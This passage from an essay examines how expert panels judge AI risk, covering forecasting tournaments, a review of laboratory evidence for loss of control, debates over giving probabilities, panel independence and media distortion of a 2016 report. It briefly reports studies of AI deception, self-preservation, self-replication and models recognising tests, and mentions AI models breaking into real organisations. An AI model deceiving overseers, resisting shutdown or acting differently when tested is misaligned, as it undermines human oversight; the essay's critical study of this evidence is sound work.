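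The data on AI are also much poorer. Weather stations have recorded temperatures for well over a century, while general-purpose AI is a few years old, and developers replace each generation before outsiders have finished studying it. Anyone can measure temperature, but AI companies decide who sees their most informative evidence, as METR found when Anthropic redacted much of the evidence it had relied on.

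Political pressure may be more alike in the two fields. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), an account of a workshop, notes that the IPCC's need for consensus has exposed it to pressure from governments that prefer low estimates. It predicts similar pressure on an equivalent body for AI, because developers have commercial and geopolitical reasons to play down the risks of their systems. That is probably true of some developers, but others advertise the dangers of their own models, which oil companies seldom did with their products.

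A forecasting tournament gives a more direct test of whether experts are too cautious about AI. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people, a mix of specialists and "superforecasters" with excellent records, to predict events in several fields. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* covers the first 38 questions with known answers. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which the specialists had given an 8.6% chance and the superforecasters 2.3%. But the same people were too optimistic about green technology. The specialists' median forecast for the 2024 price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 a kilogram, and the actual price was $7.50.

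These forecasters underestimated AI's progress. A general dislike of dramatic predictions doesn't explain the error, because they weren't cautious about hydrogen. The result doesn't show that they underestimated the risk, since faster progress isn't the same as greater danger.

### Reasons to suspect exaggeration

A panel on AI safety may attract people who already worry about it. Bengio, who chairs two of the main panels, also founded LawZero, a non-profit that aims to build safer AI. Sponsors also have interests, though these don't all favour the same conclusion. Britain's AI Security Institute, which helps to run the International AI Safety Report, exists because AI may be dangerous. Horvitz, who funded AI100, ran a Microsoft research laboratory when AI100's first panel reassured the public.

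Readers can partly guard against a one-sided panel by checking its membership list for critics. In 2026, Bengio and colleagues had Sayash Kapoor in their writing group and Arvind Narayanan among their senior advisers. Both are Princeton computer scientists and among the best-known critics of the case for existential risk.

The quality of the evidence is a more serious problem. Panels support their warnings about loss of control largely with laboratory tests, which researchers often design to provoke bad behaviour. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, examined 19 studies of eight relevant properties, such as strategic deception, self-preservation and self-replication. Three members of the team separately rated whether each test measured the property at all, whether it covered the property's full range,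 and whether the result would hold outside the laboratory. No study scored high on whether its result would hold outside the laboratory.

The reviewers judged the evidence for loss of control "weakly plausible", a grade for the quality and direction of the evidence, not an estimate of probability. Deception had the most studies, but the reviewers still couldn't tell whether models had been pursuing a goal or repeating patterns in response to artificial prompts. The evidence leaned slightly against models having situational awareness. That is awkward for Bengio's team, whose main new evidence in 2026 was that models recognise tests. However, slightly more generous scoring would change the verdict, and the review covers only models released up to mid-2025.

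The review is more credible because its verdict is more modest than one might expect from its authors. Three of the six work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigned for a pause in AI development. The team also chose studies partly for how influential they were, which would favour striking results.

A contrived test is still poor grounds for reassurance. Uuk and colleagues point out that the most convincing evidence may be impossible to collect safely. No responsible researcher, for example, would release a model onto the internet to see whether it could spread. Some of this evidence has come from accidents, as when Anthropic's models broke into real organisations in 2026.

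### Should panels give a number?

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), Narayanan and Kapoor object to more than the quality of the tests. They argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways.

One way to estimate a risk is to count similar past events, as a car insurer does, but nothing in the past resembles extinction caused by AI. Another is to calculate it from a reliable theory. Astronomers can do this for asteroids, using thousands of small impacts to estimate the frequency of large ones, but there is no such theory for AI. That leaves personal judgement, and the judgements differ widely. In the 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, and another quarter put it at 0.25% or less. The superforecasters' median was 0.38%.

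Forecasters' good record on other questions is weak evidence that their estimates of very unlikely events are accurate. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never gives an estimate below 1%. She would overstate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. Yet under a standard scoring rule, it would take about 100 million forecasts to have a 95% chance of detecting that the other forecaster was better. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should not restrict AI development on the basis of such risk estimates, and should choose policies that would help even if the risk were negligible.

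Some critics of AI risk estimates accept that one can give a probability for a unique event, a practice the blogger Scott Alexander defends in Astral Codex Ten's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*. But they argue that these estimates have too weak a basis to justify limits on people's freedom.

Hickman (2024) gives the best reply in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, though she works for the forecasting site Metaculus and so has a stake in the matter. She points out that calling a risk "negligible" is also an estimate, but one that others can't compare or check. Numbers also let people follow how a judgement changes. In the winter before Russia invaded Ukraine, newspapers and politicians used phrases such as "distinct possibility", while the Metaculus forecast rose from 34% in mid-December to 70% on 11 February, thirteen days before the invasion.

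Hickman is right that a vague word is no more reliable than the guess behind it. Her Ukrainian example is less helpful for extinction, because the question in that example had a deadline and an answer. She also suggests that people who predict AI's progress well probably understand the risk better, but the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between accuracy on the short-term questions and beliefs about existential risk.

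Narayanan and Kapoor's argument undermines low estimates of AI risk as much as high ones. If nobody can estimate the risk, the Lords had no sound basis for calling an existential catastrophe highly unlikely within ten years. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that anyone who wants to restrict freedom must justify the estimate. That is a reasonable political principle, but it isn't evidence that the risk is small. They also assert that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk, which is itself a forecast about an unprecedented event.

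Both sides favour forecasts that people can later check, such as whether AI reaches a given milestone by a given date. A panel could give numbers for those and describe its members' disagreement about extinction in words.

### Two panels, one source

When two panels give the same warning, the more independent the second panel is of the first, the more its warning should add to readers' confidence.

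Suppose, as an invented example, that a reader gives a 5% chance to the claim that some AI danger is serious, and that a panel would issue a warning 60% of the time if the danger were serious and 20% of the time if it were not. A warning is then three times as likely if the danger is serious, so the reader should multiply the odds by 3, the likelihood ratio, which raises the chance to about 14%. A warning from a second panel that worked separately, with its own evidence, would multiply the odds by 3 again and raise the chance to about 32%. But a panel that mostly read the first one's report would be likely to agree with it in any case, perhaps 90% of the time if the danger were serious and 75% if it were not. Its warning would multiply the odds by only 1.2, raising the chance from 14% to about 16%.

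| What the reader has seen | Odds that the danger is serious | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| No panel report | 1 to 19 | 5% |
| One warning | 3 to 19 | 14% |
| A second warning, independent | 9 to 19 | 32% |
| A second warning that largely repeats the first | 3.6 to 19 | 16% |

It would take about six repetitions of this kind to move the reader as far as one independent panel.

The same arithmetic shows why a panel's habits matter. A restrained panel might warn 30% of the time if the danger were serious and 5% of the time if not. Its warning would have a likelihood ratio of 6 and would raise a reader's estimate of the risk from 5% to 24%, while its silence would lower that estimate only to about 4%. If Brysse and colleagues are right that scientists tend toward restraint, warnings deserve more weight than their cautious wording suggests, and reassurance deserves less. A list of dangers that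 a panel had to produce whether or not they were serious has a likelihood ratio close to 1, so it should barely change the reader's estimate.

AI panels often share members. Bengio chaired two of them, and the contributors listed by Bengio and colleagues in 2026 include Rishi Bommasani and Scott Singer, who led the writing of the Californian report, and Vincent Conitzer and Stuart Russell, who chaired the AAAI's chapter on safety. Panels also cite each other. The UN panel cited the International AI Safety Report, and JASON had earlier cited AI100 for the opposite conclusion. Agreement among these texts is some evidence, since each panel had other members who could have objected, but it is probably closer to the last row of the table than to the row above it.

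Two studies by different authors are not fully independent if they use the same data. Brysse and colleagues called a 2009 review of climate forecasts an independent confirmation of a 2007 study, although they acknowledged that much of the data overlapped. A new team can catch mistakes in the earlier analysis, but any errors in the shared measurements will affect its results too.

### How "imminent" disappeared in 2016

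Most people read about a panel's finding in a newspaper, after several writers have shortened it. In 2016 the AI100 panel limited its reassurance to an "imminent" threat and the "near future", but retellings soon left out both limits.

On 1 September, GeekWire told readers to put away their nightmares of a robot uprising, "at least for the next 15 years". This reading was understandable because the panel had looked ahead to 2030, but the panel had never said that "near future" meant 15 years. Alan Boyle (2016), who wrote the article, also covered the report on his own blog, where his headline said that AI "won't kill us", with no time limit. According to Georgia Tech's news listing (2016), *MIT Technology Review* used the headline "AI Wants to Be Your Bro, Not Your Foe", though the panel had not suggested that AI has wants.

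Digital Trends' *Stanford study concludes next generation of robots won’t try to kill us* changed the subject from AI to robots. Its writer took the main finding from another magazine, Fast Company, and printed a slightly altered version inside quotation marks. By 29 November, Jobs & Hire's *AI Robot Isn’t Dangerous To Humankind, Stanford Study Confirms* (2016) had used Digital Trends as a source. Its headline left out "imminent" and presented a panel's judgement as something a study "confirms". The article did mention that the threat was not imminent. AI100's official result had been online for three months, but the article told readers to wait for it.

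The headlines left out more of what the panel said than the articles did, and a person who read only headlines would have concluded that AI was safe. The panel is partly to blame, because its remark that superhuman robots were probably impossible gave hurried reporters good reason to think the experts had dismissed the whole idea.

### Proposals for better reports

The simplest proposal is to print numbers beside the words for likelihood. Budescu recommends that the IPCC keep its seven likelihood terms but always add a range, which authors could narrow when the evidence allows. He would also move the boundaries between terms closer to ordinary usage and remove the overlaps. In British and Australian samples, definitions drawn from ordinary usage matched about 40% of readers' estimates, compared with 26% for the IPCC's. None of the main AI panels has adopted such a scale for its own findings.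 Bengio's team came closest in 2026, when it printed numerical forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute.

*NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) proposes that NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, run pilots of a process modelled on the IPCC. The paper also proposes using calibrated terms and attaching comments from any author or reviewer who dissents. The International AI Safety Report printed one dissent in 2024, but its later editions have no section for dissents. The US National Academies allowed dissents long before they studied AI.

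Readers would also benefit from a list of the judgements a panel has changed. Bengio and colleagues opened their 2026 edition with the main developments since the previous one. That list covers events in the world but doesn't explain changes in the report's wording, such as why it no longer mentions a "broad consensus" about current systems. The National Academies' second committee on work did better by stating what its predecessor had failed to foresee.

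The political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. asked climate scientists in 2008 to compare old projections rigorously with what happened, and Brysse and colleagues agreed with him. AI100's standing committee similarly hoped in 2016 that the first report would be useful for "both its failures and successes" at prediction. No AI panel seems to have scored its predecessor's claims one by one. The Forecasting Research Institute could score its 38 questions because it had fixed the dates and measurements in advance, but few sentences in AI100's first report specify both.
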